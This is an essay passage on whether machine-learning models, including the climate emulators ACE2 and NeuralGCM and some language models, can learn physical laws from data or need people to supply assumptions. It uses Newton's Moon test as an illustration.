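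*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared temperature trends from 1981 to 2014 in ERA5 with those in 37 runs each of ACE2 and NeuralGCM. A trend counted as captured if the ERA5 value fell within the middle 90% of a model's runs. Both models captured the unusually fast warming of the Arctic, which was partly expected because both were given the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. ACE2 did better on near-surface warming over the rest of the globe, and on how warming varied with height outside the tropics. NeuralGCM overestimated the surface trend in the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. It did better than ACE2 on the temperature trend for the hottest day of the year in the American Midwest, but both models underestimated that trend in the Southwest.

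Rucker and colleagues find it surprising that ACE2, the model with no equations, did so well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equations. ACE2 also received the concentration of carbon dioxide, which NeuralGCM did not, its training data went back to 1940 instead of 1979, and it uses a finer horizontal grid.

Conventional models, which consist of physical equations and approximations, did worse than both learned models on warming high above the tropics. Earlier researchers have blamed the conventional models' rules for convection, the rising of warm, moist air in columns too narrow for the models' grids to resolve. If they are right, the learned models did better there because people had given the conventional models an inaccurate relation for convection.

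None of this tests an unfamiliar climate. Rucker and colleagues describe the trends as in-distribution and distinguish their study from experiments that warm the oceans by two to four degrees. Kochkov and colleagues, who developed NeuralGCM, reported in 2024 that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates, where equations might be expected to help most. The likely reason is that the equations of motion govern only part of the calculation. They hold in any climate, but the network learned its rules for clouds and convection from the recent one.

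### Whether people have to supply the relation

The dispute that remains is whether people must put such relations in, or whether a system could learn them from wide enough data.

The case for having people supply assumptions is that only a few are needed and more data have been a poor substitute. A few assumptions that apply to nearly everything that moves were enough to make the force readable from a small network. Twenty billion tokens had not been enough without them, and Kang and colleagues' networks did not learn that a ball keeps its speed even from a hundred times more videos. *From Kepler to Newton* makes the strong claim that a network cannot learn the law at all without such assumptions.

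That is more than the experiments show. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on simple waves divided into bins, to measure how well each network learned which bins are neighbours. The remaining error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Data can therefore stand in for the assumption that space is smooth, at a price. The price rises, because with 7,000 bins the improvement slowed markedly as the training set approached 100 million tokens.

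Those who favour learning can also argue that a system could learn a general assumption from other subjects. Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives one way, since training a network to solve many tasks at once favours representing the variables those tasks share. The small network that learned to use trigonometry for modular addition is another example, although weight decay helped. ACE2 also matched or beat a model that contained the equations, at least in a familiar climate.

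Newton's work may be the best argument for giving a system data from many domains instead of ever more from one. He found gravity without collecting more positions of planets, and one of his main checks compared the Moon with falling objects on Earth. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so an inverse-square law predicts that it accelerates towards the Earth at 9.81/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its distance and its period of 27.3 days give the same figure. Together, the falling objects and the Moon supported a law that neither could have established alone.

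Defenders of supplied relations can reply that the agreement between the figures would be noticed only by someone who already suspects that stones and the Moon obey the same law, and who thinks to measure distance from the Earth's centre. Both ideas are in the physics textbooks that a language model is trained on, but the model may not apply them. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other 440 values. The models were told that the positions belonged to a planet orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers were forces. An inverse-square curve through any one of the ten values would have given all the rest, but most of the models' answers were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the test would be inexpensive to repeat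 on them.
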